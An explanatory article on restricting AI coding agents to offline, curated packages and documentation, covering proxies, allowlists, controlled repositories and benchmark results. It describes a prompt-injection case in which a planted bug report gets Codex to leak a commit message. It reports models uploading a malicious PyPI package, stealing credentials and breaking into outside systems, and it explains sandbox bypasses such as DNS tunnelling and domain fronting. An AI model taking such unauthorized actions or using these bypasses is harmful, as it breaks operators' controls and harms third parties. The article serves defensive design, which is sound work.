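# Restricting AI agents to offline, curated packages and documentation: what is lost and what is gained

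## What does it mean to give an AI agent only offline, curated sources?

An AI coding agent is a program that takes a software task described in ordinary language and carries it out by running commands and editing files. Human programmers use the internet for such work because much of it consists of fetching what other people have written, such as libraries, manuals and answers to obscure error messages. Many operators give their agents the same access. Others put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent's commands can read, change and contact. They block the open internet and supply software and documentation that they control. Companies do this with the coding products their staff use, and AI laboratories do it in some of the environments where they train and test models. The restriction removes some of the agent's abilities and some of the operator's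 risk. How much it removes depends on exactly what the agent can still reach, which the phrase "no internet access" describes only loosely.

### From task to result

In *What is agentic engineering?*, the programmer Simon Willison defines agents as systems that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop has two software components, a large language model and a harness. The model is a program trained on text to continue whatever text it receives. The harness is ordinary software that sends text to the model and acts on what comes back.

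*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), by Michael Bolin of OpenAI, describes how the company's coding agent, Codex, works through a task. The harness assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools the model may request, a note on the working folder, and the user's task. The model returns either a request for a tool call, typically a command to run, or a message with no tool call, which ends the loop. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. One task can take hundreds of these rounds, and the main product is usually the changed code on disk rather than the final message.

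The model in this arrangement only produces text. In a test run described in course slides from UT Austin, the model picks the next step, the harness checks it against policy, the operating system runs the tests, and the result, "2 failed, 14 passed", goes back into the model's context. No files change and no commands open connections until the harness acts, so an operator can block those connections in the software around the model, whatever text the model produces. However, Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the tool that runs shell commands, and that other tools a user attaches must enforce their own limits. An agent whose commands have no network access can therefore still have a search tool with access.

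Much of an agent's work needs no network access beyond the connection to the model. The agent can read and edit a project's files and run the project's tests on an isolated machine. It normally uses the wider network to install packages, read documentation, search for an error message, copy example code, or call a service.

A package is a bundle of code that its author publishes under a name and a version number so that other programs can use it. Packages usually come from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, where anyone can download packages and almost anyone can publish them. A package that a program needs to work is called a dependency, and dependencies can have dependencies of their own. For example, FastAPI, a popular Python package for writing web services, depends on a package called Starlette, so installing FastAPI also installs Starlette.

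An agent looks things up when its training and the project's files don't contain the information it needs, typically because of an unfamiliar library version or an unexplained build error. *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration* (Daniel Vaughan, 2026) lists documentation, changelog entries and answers from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow among the things Codex retrieves. Apart from lookups, the agent may need a live connection to test software that calls a service such as a payment provider or a hosted database.

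*Experimenting with Starlette 1.0 with Claude skills* (Willison, 2026) records a session that includes several of these steps. Starlette had just reached version 1.0, which broke compatibility with the older code that language models had learned from. Willison asked Anthropic's model Claude to copy the Starlette repository from GitHub and write a reference document with examples of every feature. In a new conversation with that document available, he asked for a task-management application, and Claude built one that worked. While testing it, Claude also installed httpx, a package that Starlette's test client needs but that Willison had not mentioned in his request. Willison reports no run without the reference document, so we don't know whether Claude needed it.

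Operators can do some of the fetching before the agent starts work. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a two-phase scheme for the cloud version of Codex, in which a setup phase installs the specified dependencies over the network and the agent then works offline by default. While offline, the agent can use what was installed during setup but can't fetch anything that nobody foresaw it needing, such as httpx.

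### Offline is one restriction, curated is another

"Offline" limits where the agent can connect, while "curated" limits what content it can obtain, by whatever route. Either limit can easily be imposed without the other, but people tend to conflate them because a common strict setup, a sealed sandbox with a small stock of approved packages, imposes both.

If a company copies all of PyPI to an internal server and blocks everything else, its agents can fairly be called offline, but they can still get every malicious package that was on PyPI on the day of the copy. Cached web search, which searches stored copies of web pages without contacting the live sites, has a similar weakness. The stored pages are whatever a crawler could collect, and storing them prevents later changes but does not make them trustworthy. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that its stored pages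 can still contain wrong or outdated information and malicious instructions.

Suppose instead that the package installer accepts only packages a security team has approved, while the agent's other commands may connect anywhere. The company has curated its packages, but the agent can still send the company's source code to any server.

An allowlist limits programs in the sandbox to listed destinations, but it mostly doesn't curate what they can download there. The preset list in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* has 71 domains, including github.com, pypi.org and npmjs.org, where almost anyone can publish. NVIDIA describes a tighter rule for OpenShell, its sandbox software. Only package managers may connect to the registry, and the operator can replace PyPI with an internal registry. If that registry holds only vetted packages, the rule also limits which packages the programs can download.

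Limiting an agent's connections mainly stops what goes out, such as stolen code or attacks on other people's machines, while limiting its content mainly stops what comes in. Each restriction also partly backs up the other. For example, if the agent obeys an instruction to post a secret file to an attacker's server, a sealed sandbox still blocks the upload.

### Six levels of access

Operators combine these restrictions in many ways, but six levels cover most combinations. Three terms in the table are new. A fixed image is a stored copy of a complete file system from which the sandbox starts. A controlled repository is a package source that the operator runs and the agent must use instead of public registries. A documentation snapshot is a stored copy of the documentation for known versions, taken on a known date.

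| Level of access | What it still permits |
|---|---|
| No network, fixed image | Using the software and files that the operator built in beforehand |
| Controlled repository only | Installing further packages, if the operator's repository supplies them |
| Repository plus documentation snapshot | Reading manuals and release notes too, as they stood on the snapshot's date |
| Cached web search | Searching stored pages from the web at large, whoever wrote them |
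| Allowlisted live sites | Fetching current content from named sites, and often sending data to them |
| Open internet | Contacting any public address, including an attacker's |

The order of these levels is rough, and real configurations skip some of them. Codex has separate settings for web search and for the network access of commands. By default, its search is cached and its commands have no network access. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, for its own staff, the company permits only cached search, lets Codex contact expected destinations, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) describes another level, between cached and live search, that OpenAI added in June 2026. In this mode, search queries go out live, but the agent can open only pages whose addresses OpenAI's server has approved.

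The names of products' settings are not a reliable guide to how restricted an agent is. According to Kiro's *Internet Access*, the most restrictive setting in Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, still lets the agent copy repositories from GitHub and propose changes to them.

An agent with "no network" usually still has one connection, because the model normally runs on its provider's machines and the harness has to reach it. Docker, whose software many developers use to isolate programs, warns that a policy permitting only package sites would cut a coding agent off from its model. An operator can remove this connection by running the model on local hardware. Otherwise, "offline" applies only to the commands that the agent runs.

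### Hostile text, hostile packages and the agent's own actions

Operators accept these limits because of three dangers, one of which is hostile text. The harness appends whatever a tool returns to the same prompt that carries the user's request, so an agent can end up treating text in a web page or bug report as instructions. Prompt injection means placing text in such material to make an agent follow someone else's instructions. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a user asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub. The person who filed the report asks for the output of a short script, which sends the message attached to the latest code change to the attacker's server. The request looks like any other bug report, and a human programmer in a hurry might also run the script.

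Hostile packages are a more direct risk, since installing a package puts someone else's code on the machine and often runs some of it immediately. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a cybersecurity test. The package reached 15 real systems in the roughly one hour it was live, Fortune (2026) reported. One of them belonged to a security company that automatically installs Python packages to scan them for malware. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Claude's code took credentials there and used them to reach further infrastructure. Such packages normally come from human attackers, but they reach victims through the registry in the same way.

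That incident also illustrates the remaining danger, which is that the agent itself does something unwanted to an outside system. Nobody had tricked Claude with hostile text. In another test that Anthropic disclosed at the same time, an internal research model could not reach its fictional target, scanned roughly 9,000 others, and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise and stopped. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The instructions could not block that connection. Misconfiguration does not explain every case, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized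 actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

These were hacking exercises, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards of released products, so the exercises are weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would do such things. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes a milder case that is closer to everyday work. Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a scientific analysis tool that a university hosts, found a vulnerability in a script, and used it to run commands on the university's server. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of this group of cases minimal, and in October 2026 it restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations.

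GitHub's *Customizing or disabling the firewall for Copilot coding agent* justifies the limits on Copilot, the company's own agent, by noting that either malicious instructions or the agent's own surprising behaviour could leak code. Blocking a connection works the same way against both, but it doesn't prevent damage inside the sandbox. Willison's list of risks from unattended agents starts with commands that delete or mangle files, which an agent can run without a network.

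### An upgrade to a version the model has never seen

Suppose a hypothetical company runs a small web service on an old 0.x version of Starlette and asks an agent to move it to version 1.0, which came out after the agent's model finished training. The change is real and prompted Willison's experiment. In the older versions, programmers used two parameters, `on_startup` and `on_shutdown`, to set what runs when a service starts and stops. Version 1.0 uses a single `lifespan` function instead. The code before its pause point runs at start-up, and the code after it runs at shutdown.

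The agent must update the version number in the project's dependency list, install Starlette 1.0 with compatible versions of the other packages, and run the tests. It then finds that the service no longer starts, so it must learn the new mechanism, rewrite the start-up code and test again. For this it needs the new package and an account of what changed. The old project contains neither, and the model may not know them. The task is probably harder than building Willison's new application, because the existing code is full of the old pattern and the model learned the same pattern in training.

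With a fixed image, the agent can't get past installation unless the operator included version 1.0. If the package is there, the agent can try to work out the new mechanism from the source code on disk. A controlled repository lets the agent install 1.0 if it holds both that version and its dependencies, including httpx. A documentation snapshot helps if it dates from after the release, but an older one may still describe parameters that no longer work and so reinforce the model's mistake. Cached web search may find the release notes, though OpenAI says its index can lack new pages.

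With pypi.org and github.com on an allowlist, the agent can fetch the real package and the project's documentation, which is about all Willison's session used. The open internet adds blog posts, forum answers and migration guides. Some would save the agent time, but any of them could have been planted by someone who expects agents to search for help with Starlette 1.0.

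## How does a sandbox control which connections an agent can make?

Early in the Starlette upgrade, the agent runs pip, Python's package installer, and pip tries to contact pypi.org. Most products that restrict agents handle this in roughly the same way. The operating system blocks outgoing connections except those through a proxy, a separate program that makes connections for other programs and blocks any the operator hasn't permitted.

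### One request from start to finish

INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network* describes a small working version of this design. Its author, a software developer, runs agents in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a Mac. A proxy called Squid runs on the Mac itself, outside the virtual machine. In that setup, pip's request would go as follows:

1. pip knows the server by name, but networks deliver data to numeric addresses. With ordinary access, pip would ask a name server for the address of pypi.org and connect to it directly.
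2. The virtual machine's firewall drops that direct connection. Its policy is default deny, which means that it blocks all outgoing traffic except for a few listed cases, mainly name lookups, local traffic and connections to the proxy.
3. pip turns to the proxy instead. It finds the proxy's address in an environment variable, a setting that programs inherit when they start, and sends a CONNECT request for pypi.org on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic.
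4. Squid checks the port and compares the name with a text file of allowed domains.
5. If both pass, Squid looks up the address, opens the connection and relays the encrypted data. If not, it refuses and writes the refusal to its log.

One installation needs several such requests. pip reads the list of available versions at pypi.org but downloads the files from files.pythonhosted.org, so an allowlist with only pypi.org blocks the installation. Operators can find gaps like this in the log. INNOQ's author has 12 entries on the allowlist and rarely needs to change it. Docker's *Policies* shows a similar log, with each host, the rule that matched it and the number of requests. GitHub also adds the blocked address and the command responsible to Copilot's pull request (the change it proposes), where reviewers can see them.

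### Why the rule has to sit outside the agent's process

Many programs follow the environment variable in step 3, but any program can ignore it, and an agent can clear it when starting a command. INNOQ's author tested this by running a download tool without the proxy settings. Such a command never contacts the proxy, so only the firewall can block it. The firewall runs inside the virtual machine, so the author also warns that only the administrator account should be able to edit its files, to keep the agent from rewriting the rules.

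Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives sandboxed commands no direct route to the network. On Linux, it runs each command in a separate network namespace, a private copy of the system's networking with no connection to the real network. The proxy runs outside the namespace, so the limit holds whatever command the model writes. The sandbox also blocks writes to Claude Code's settings files, because a command that could edit them could give itself more access.

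This strictness breaks some legitimate programs. Most database drivers bypass the proxy, so they fail in Claude Code's sandbox even when their server is on the allowlist. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) describes a similar failure in June 2026. A configuration change had sent the agent's own connection to GitLab through the sandbox's proxy, which didn't support WebSocket, a protocol for long-lived two-way connections. Some agent jobs couldn't start with the sandbox on until GitLab reverted the change.

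Such failures are a reason to let commands run outside the sandbox, and Claude Code lets Claude retry a failed command there. The user normally has to approve the retry, but it runs without asking if an existing rule permits the command or if Claude Code is in the mode that skips permission prompts. An operator who wants the sandbox's restrictions enforced has to turn this option off.

### Name lookups need their own rule

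INNOQ's firewall lets programs send name lookups to any server, which malicious code can use to leak data. Suppose such code has found a password in the sandbox. It can't connect to the attacker's site, evil.example, but it can look up a made-up name such as `password123.evil.example`. The lookup goes to the name server for evil.example, which the attacker runs, and the attacker reads the password from the requested name. This is called DNS (Domain Name System) tunnelling. INNOQ plans to close the gap, possibly by limiting lookups to specific servers. That would not fully close it, because an ordinary name server passes on lookups that it can't answer itself. It is safer to have the proxy do all the lookups, and only for names on the allowlist. Claude Code's proxy checks the allowlist before it looks up a name.

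A second problem is that the owner of a name decides which address it points to. A permitted name could point to a machine on the company's internal network, or start doing so just after the sandbox has checked it, a trick known as DNS rebinding. Codex blocks names that resolve to private addresses, even if they are on the allowlist. OpenAI describes this check as best-effort, because complete protection would require tying the connection to the exact address that Codex checked. Claude Code has a narrower check. It refuses names that lead only to the user's own machine or to the address where cloud servers can obtain credentials, but it connects to permitted names on a private company network.

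This difference matters for companies that run their own package repository, which will often have a private address. Claude Code can reach it once its name is on the allowlist. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex needs a further setting, which turns off the guard on local and private networks.

### Rules by site, by method and by program

Most allowlists consist of domain names, but the same entry can mean different things in different products. In Copilot's firewall, an entry for a domain also covers its subdomains, while in Docker's and Codex's rules it covers only the exact name. Docker's pattern `*.pypi.org` covers subdomains but not pypi.org itself. Docker's sample command for package managers lists only that pattern, so under Docker's matching rules it wouldn't let pip read PyPI's index at pypi.org.

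Products also differ in how they resolve conflicts between rules. Docker's *Network policies*, from March 2026, gave precedence to the more specific rule, so an operator could block a domain and still permit one server within it. By May, a rule that blocked a domain took precedence even over a more specific one, as it does in Codex. The change is more cautious, but it would break a policy written for the earlier version.

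Broad patterns allow too many connections. GitLab's optional list of recommended sites, for example, includes `*.s3.amazonaws.com`. Anyone with an Amazon account can create storage under that domain, so an attacker could use it to receive data.

Operators can also restrict what a request does. Web requests have a method, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting data. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI lets the operator permit only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which by convention change nothing on the server. This would have stopped the planted bug report that had Codex send a commit message to an outside server, because the script used POST, but a script could still have put the same message in the address of a GET request. The restriction can also block downloads, because Git, the standard tool for copying code repositories, normally uses POST even when it only downloads. With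 this restriction, the agent could fetch an archive of Starlette's code from GitHub but probably couldn't clone the repository.

Rules based on which program is connecting are rarer. NVIDIA's OpenShell identifies the program making each connection and lets only package managers contact the registry. Other products check the text of the command. For its own staff, OpenAI lets Codex run certain read-only commands, such as one that lists pull requests, outside the sandbox without approval. Claude Code has a similar list of commands excluded from the sandbox. Anthropic warns that if the list includes a program that acts on a file in the project, Claude can write that file and then run the program with the user's full access.

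Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands in place of the user, grants network access separately for each command. Claude states which hosts a command needs, the second model assesses the command and the hosts together, and the permission ends when the command does. An install command could then reach the package registry without giving access to everything that runs afterwards. The protection depends on how well the second model judges each request.

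### What a proxy can see in encrypted traffic

Almost all of this traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. A proxy that only relays it can observe the server's name, the port, and how much data passes and when. It can't read the requested path, the HTTP method or the content. Enforcing a rule about methods or paths therefore requires something that can read the request.

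The server's name can also be misleading, because the requesting program supplies it. Many large hosting services serve thousands of sites from the same machines. A program can request a permitted site on such a service through the proxy, then request a different one inside the encrypted connection. This technique is called domain fronting, and Anthropic acknowledges that code in Claude Code's sandbox could use it to bypass the allowlist.

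A proxy can read encrypted traffic by presenting its own certificate to the program, decrypting the request, and encrypting it again for the real server. Docker's proxy worked this way by default in March 2026. Programs in the sandbox have to trust the proxy's certificate, and some reject it because they accept only one particular certificate. For those programs, Docker offered a bypass that relayed the data unread, but the proxy could not detect domain fronting in that traffic. INNOQ's setup does not decrypt traffic because of the work of installing the certificate everywhere a program might look for it.

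Decryption can also keep passwords and access tokens out of the sandbox. An experimental Claude Code setting gives commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real token in requests to approved hosts. Malicious code in the sandbox can then steal only the placeholder. The setting does not filter content, though, and inspecting traffic cannot make a permitted site trustworthy. An attacker who compromises an approved service can use the allowlist to get past the sandbox's network restrictions (InfoQ, 2026).

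### Network first, agent second

The two-phase design, which Codex's cloud version uses, installs packages before the agent starts and then gives the agent less network access or none. Codex's set-up script has unrestricted internet access. It can also use the operator's secrets, such as a password for a private package source, but Codex removes them before the agent starts. Copilot's agent is similar. In the example in GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*, the set-up steps install the project's JavaScript dependencies, and the firewall doesn't apply to those steps.

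The order protects well against prompt injection, because no model reads web pages while the network is open. It protects much less against hostile packages, because a package that runs code during installation runs it in the phase with the most network access and, in Codex's case, while the secrets are still present.

GitLab is more exposed here. Its *Configure flow execution* warns that set-up scripts run before the sandbox starts and outside it, with access to the login token of the user who triggered the flow (GitLab's term for an automated agent task). GitLab's security guidance says that anyone who can change the configuration file can affect what runs under the credentials of every colleague who later starts a flow. GitLab reads the file only from the project's main branch, so a company can reduce the risk by requiring review of changes to that branch.

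The Starlette upgrade is also difficult with two phases. Set-up scripts commonly install whatever the project's dependency list names, which at the start of this task is still the old version. The agent can change the list to 1.0 but can't install it. Someone has to add Starlette 1.0 and its dependencies to the set-up script beforehand, or merge the changed list and start a second run.

### Four requests under three policies

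Suppose the agent's commands make the same four requests during the upgrade under each of three policies. The first is the two-phase design, in which the agent has no network access. The second permits connections only to the company's own package repository. The third permits connections to a preset list of development sites, like the one OpenAI offers for Codex.

| The agent asks for | No network after set-up | Company repository only | Preset list of development sites |
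|---|---|---|---|
| The Starlette 1.0 package | No, unless set-up installed it | Yes, if the repository supplies it | Yes, from PyPI |
| A page on Starlette's documentation site | No | No | No |
| Starlette's source code on GitHub | No | No | Yes |
| A migration guide on an unfamiliar blog | No | No | No |

Under the second policy, the operator also has to configure pip to use the company's repository. Otherwise pip tries to connect to pypi.org and the proxy blocks it. The agent can't reach the documentation site even under the third policy, because no general-purpose list includes every package's site. The agent loses little, since the documentation's source files are also on GitHub.

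A policy can also require a person's approval for a connection instead of blocking it, as OpenAI's does for its own staff. That person would then have to decide whether the blog looks safe. The table covers only the agent's commands. Codex's cached search does not go through the proxy for commands, so it might return both the documentation page and the blog post under any of these policies.

### Defaults in current products

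The products differ most in what they permit by default. These defaults change often, so the table gives the date of each product's documentation. The GitLab row is based on GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*.

| Product | Date | What the agent's commands can reach by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex, on the user's machine | June 2026 | Nothing, unless the user approves a request |
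| OpenAI Codex, in the cloud | June 2026 | Nothing once set-up has finished |
| Anthropic Claude Code, on the user's machine | October 2026 | Any site, because the sandbox is off; once it is on, no site until someone approves it |
| GitHub Copilot's agent | August 2026 | GitHub and a recommended list, mainly package and container registries |
| Docker Sandboxes | May 2026 | Whatever the user chooses at first start: all sites, common development sites, or none |
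| GitLab Duo, on GitLab's runners or the company's own | November 2026 | The company's GitLab site, GitLab's agent service and the local machine |
| Kiro, web version | October 2026 | One of three levels, with no stated default: connected code hosts, common package sites, or all sites |

Two months earlier, in March 2026, a new Docker sandbox could reach the whole public internet, and its default policy blocked only private networks and the user's own machine. E2B, a company that hosts sandboxes for agents, still leaves internet access on by default. Its sandboxes protect the user's computer from the agent, but they don't stop data from leaving unless the operator adds network rules.

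Codex's local settings are easy to misconfigure because one switch turns on network access for commands and another turns on the proxy that enforces the allowlist. Turning on network access without the proxy gives commands unrestricted access, while turning on only the proxy leaves them with none.

Preset lists save work, but they are broad. Kiro's list of common dependencies matches OpenAI's preset list for Codex except for two added Amazon domains. GitLab's recommended list has more than 100 entries and is off by default, and GitLab warns that code could use those sites to send data out.

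In a company, it also matters who can widen the list. GitHub (2025) first put this control in each repository's settings, which could be used to add sites or turn the firewall off. Since April 2026, an organization's administrators have been able to fix these settings for all repositories, although by default each repository still decides (GitHub, *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). GitLab has a strict mode in which projects can block more sites but can't allow any. University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes a trial of a less centralized option. Each project starts from Docker's list of common sites and keeps its additions in a file beside the code, so a colleague sees every new domain during review.

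### When the sandbox cannot start

These rules work only if the sandbox is running. Sandboxes depend on operating system features that may be missing or switched off, particularly when the agent runs inside a container. If the sandbox can't start, the software may carry on without protection, which is called failing open, or refuse to run, which is called failing closed.

By default, GitLab runs a flow even if the job can't create its sandbox, and the flow can then reach any destination that its host machine can. GitLab logs a warning, but an unattended job may finish before anyone reads it. Claude Code also runs commands unprotected if its sandbox can't start, unless the operator sets it to exit instead. Codex refuses to run a command if macOS can't enforce the chosen policy. Kilo, another coding agent, has its sandbox off by default, but blocks the affected tool if the sandbox is on and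 can't be enforced, according to Kilo's *Sandboxing*.

Failing open lets people keep working when failing closed could lock them out of the sandbox. INNOQ's author tried cutting off the virtual machine's network whenever the firewall rules failed to load, but this made the machine unusable because the author's own access ran over the same network. The author replaced the cutoff with a flashing warning on the command line, which is reasonable for a developer who is watching but wouldn't help with an agent that runs overnight.

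GitLab administrators can turn on "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes a job fail instead of running unprotected. Individual projects can't override this setting. However, it only checks for a command called `srt`, the program that creates the sandbox. A project that supplies its own image or set-up script controls which program runs under that name, so GitLab says the setting can't guarantee isolation for such projects. For jobs that may run without the sandbox, GitLab recommends a firewall on the machine that hosts the job. This firewall would also limit a project that supplied a fake `srt`.

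## How does a controlled package repository work, and what happens when something is missing?

A controlled repository accepts the same requests as PyPI or npm, so pip and other installers only need a different address in their settings. The packages an agent can download depend on how the operator fills the repository.

### Four ways to supply packages

A pull-through proxy fetches a package from the public registry when someone first requests it and keeps a copy for later requests. A full mirror copies the whole registry in advance and updates the copy on a schedule. An approved-only repository holds only packages and versions that someone has checked and admitted. A fixed image needs no repository, because it already contains every package the agent will get.

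| Design | What the agent can install | Who decides what gets in | If a package is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-through proxy | Anything on the public registry | Anyone who can publish there | The proxy fetches it on request |
| Full mirror | Anything that was public at the last update | Anyone who can publish there | A new release arrives with the next update |
| Approved-only repository | Approved versions of approved packages | The operator's reviewers | Someone has to request and review it |
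| Packages in the image | Nothing more | Whoever builds the image | Someone has to rebuild the image |

A pull-through proxy controls the route that packages take, but without further rules it doesn't control their content. It can easily be mistaken for a vetted source because the packages come from an address inside the company. If an agent requests a malicious package five minutes after an attacker publishes it, the proxy fetches it like any other. It may even keep supplying its stored copy after the public registry has removed the original.

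The proxy does let the operator permit a single connection, log which sandbox installed which version, and keep copies of packages that are later deleted from the public registry. In 2016, left-pad's author removed the 11-line npm package from the registry, which broke the builds of many projects that depended on it indirectly. The proxy is also a convenient place to enforce rules about content, such as a list of banned packages or a delay before new releases can be installed. If the rule is to block everything except approved versions, the proxy becomes an approved-only repository.

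A full mirror of PyPI takes up tens of terabytes, most of which a single company will never use. Mirroring everything makes sense mainly on networks with no outside connection, where staff have to carry updates in on disks.

An approved-only repository takes reviewers' time. They have to approve each version of a package, so a security fix for a package they approved last year goes into the same queue as a new request. If the queue is slow, agents keep installing versions with known flaws.

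Packages in the image can be enough on their own if someone knows the task in advance. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) provides an image for each of 642 programming tasks from real projects and lets the sandbox contact only the model while the agent works. Claude Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the tasks. Some of that success may come from memory, since the projects and their fixes were public before the model's training. The team could also test each image by running a known solution in it, which an operator with a new task can't do. Even so, one image lacked a module that the project needed, and the team discarded another task because its image lacked a program that a test required.

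### One installation, step by step

Suppose the agent in the Starlette upgrade runs pip against the company's repository, and the sandbox permits the connection. The installation then goes as follows:

1. **Name lookup.** pip asks the repository for its list of Starlette files. If the repository has none, an approved-only repository returns an error, while a pull-through proxy asks PyPI.
2. **Version choice.** pip discards files that don't fit the sandbox's operating system, its Python version or the version the agent asked for. It normally picks the newest of the rest.
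3. **Dependency resolution.** pip reads which packages that version needs and repeats the first two steps for each of them, and then for their dependencies. If two packages need incompatible versions of a third, pip goes back and tries other releases.
4. **Checksum.** pip downloads the files. If the project has recorded checksums for them, pip compares each file with its checksum and stops if they differ.
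5. **Build and install.** pip unpacks ready-built packages into place. If only source code is available, it first runs the package's own build code.

The version choice can mislead an agent, because "newest" means the newest version in this repository. If the repository has Starlette only up to 0.x, an agent that tells pip to upgrade it gets the last 0.x release and no error. If the agent explicitly requests 1.0, pip reports that it found no matching version. pip prints much the same error when the package needs a different Python version, or when a setting prevents pip from searching any repository.

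At least one agent has confused these causes. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) describes a task in which agents had to repair a broken pip installation. The researchers had also added `no-index`, a setting that stops pip from searching repositories. The paper compares two runs by GPT-OSS-120B that both got pip running. In one run, the agent inspected pip's settings, removed the restriction and installed a package. In the other, it blamed the Python version without checking the settings and declared the repair complete. Removing the setting was correct in this task, but operators also use it deliberately to make pip install only from a local folder. An agent that removes it in that case undoes the operator's policy, which is another reason to enforce the policy outside the agent's process.

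A lockfile settles most of the choices in steps 2 and 3 in advance by recording the exact version and checksum of every package a project uses, including indirect dependencies. A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. The agent therefore installs the same files the developers did, or the installation fails.

A lockfile's checksums protect against a file that changes after the lockfile is created, but they don't show that the file was safe in the first place. They protect least during an upgrade. The old lockfile has no checksum for Starlette 1.0, so the agent has to create a new one, which records the checksum of whatever the repository supplied. A reviewer would have to compare that checksum with one from a trusted source.

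Scripts in npm packages can run during installation, like the build code in step 5. Operators can configure pip to accept only prebuilt packages and npm to ignore install scripts. Even then, a package's code still runs when the agent's program uses it, and some packages will break because they need their install scripts.

### The same method in older build systems

Operators took most of this from people who build software without network access. Debian, a Linux distribution, forbids packages in its main archive to use the network while they build, and their build tools and libraries must come from Debian's own archive. Nix, a package manager, builds software in a sandbox with no network. It allows downloads only if the package's author has stated the checksum of the result in advance. Bazel, Google's build tool, fetches outside code before it compiles anything and can block the network during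 compilation.

The main goal of these projects was reproducible builds, in which the same source code still produces the same program years later. Like Codex's two-phase design, they fetch what they need first and then work offline. That order suits a build better than an agent, because people know a build's dependencies before it starts.

In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that build whole projects, agents can install anything while they work, but the project's tests run in a new container that has none of those installations and may have no network. The benchmark's instructions therefore require the agent to record every library and system package in the project's files. An operator could use the same check to turn an agent's exploratory work into a list of packages to approve.

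### How much work depends on installing things

Several benchmarks test whether agents can get unfamiliar software running. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a code repository and asks for a script that sets it up. *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) starts the agent in a bare Linux sandbox, where it may also have to configure databases and background services. *SetupX* (2026) introduces an agent that reuses repairs from earlier attempts, and tests it on 100 Python repositories. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reports SetupX's results alongside those of Claude Code.

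Two other benchmarks test more than installation. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides a research paper, its code and a fresh machine, and checks whether one of the paper's experiments runs. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) requires configuration files that make a set of services start, connect to each other and stay up.

| Benchmark | Size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
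| EnvBench | 329 Python and 665 Java or Kotlin repositories | 6.7% and 29.5% for the best agent |
| SetupBench | 93 tasks | 38.9–57.4% on repositories, 20.0–53.3% on databases |
| SetupX | 100 Python repositories | 92% for SetupX, 73% for Claude Code |
| DeployBench | 51 research projects | 7.8–51.0% across five models |
| FDE-Bench | 136 deployment tasks | 52.9–75.0% across seven models |

These rates aren't comparable. EnvBench's are low partly because it used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and partly because it excluded every repository that a simple script could set up. On a sample of 30 Python repositories, scripts written by experts passed only 66.7% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the best agent. The rates also depend on how success is measured. EnvBench checks Python projects for missing imports without running them, and Matter cites SetupX's finding that 90% of repositories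 passed this kind of check but only 38% passed when the packages were imported.

These benchmarks show that installation is a large and difficult part of the work, but they don't show what an agent loses when the operator restricts its sources, because none of them compares the same agent with and without the restriction. Many of the failures had little to do with missing packages. In DeployBench, 102 of 181 failures came from agents that stopped too early, often after testing something easier than the paper's experiment. FDE-Bench's agents could reach only package and image registries, through a logged proxy, but their largest group of failures came from services that didn't start properly or stay up.

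Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 models on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, under increasingly strict policies. The reference solutions for 36 of the 89 tasks use the network, which suggests how common the need for outside material is. The strictest policy allowed access to 205 domains, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

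The network restriction probably accounts for little of this. When Davidovich and colleagues removed only the administrator rights and left the network open, success already fell to 66.9%. One likely reason is that installing system packages normally requires those rights. We also can't infer from the small remaining drop how much an approved-only repository would lower success, because the 205 allowed domains included major public package sources. For all but one task, the agent could in principle find an equivalent of whatever the allowlist blocked. For example, it could get R packages from conda-forge when CRAN, their usual source, was unreachable.

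The losses were concentrated in tasks whose reference solutions no longer worked under the policy. When such a task could still be solved another way, success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, compared with 73.8% to 71.8% for tasks whose reference solutions still worked. An operator with a record of past tasks could replay them under a proposed policy to find out where it will lower success.

### What a list of approved packages leaves out

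The most common gap is probably the indirect dependency. If reviewers admit Starlette 1.0 but not anyio, a package it needs for handling many requests at once, pip can't install Starlette. httpx is easier to overlook because Starlette lists it as optional. A tool that copies only required dependencies leaves it out, and the agent discovers the gap only when it runs the tests. Dependencies also vary by operating system. PyTorch, a machine learning library, needs several Nvidia packages on Linux that it doesn't need on a Mac, so a list made on a developer's Mac may be incomplete for a Linux sandbox.

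Build tools cause similar failures. When pip has only a package's source code, it has to install the tools needed to build it. These tools often don't appear in the project's lockfile, because the finished program doesn't use them.

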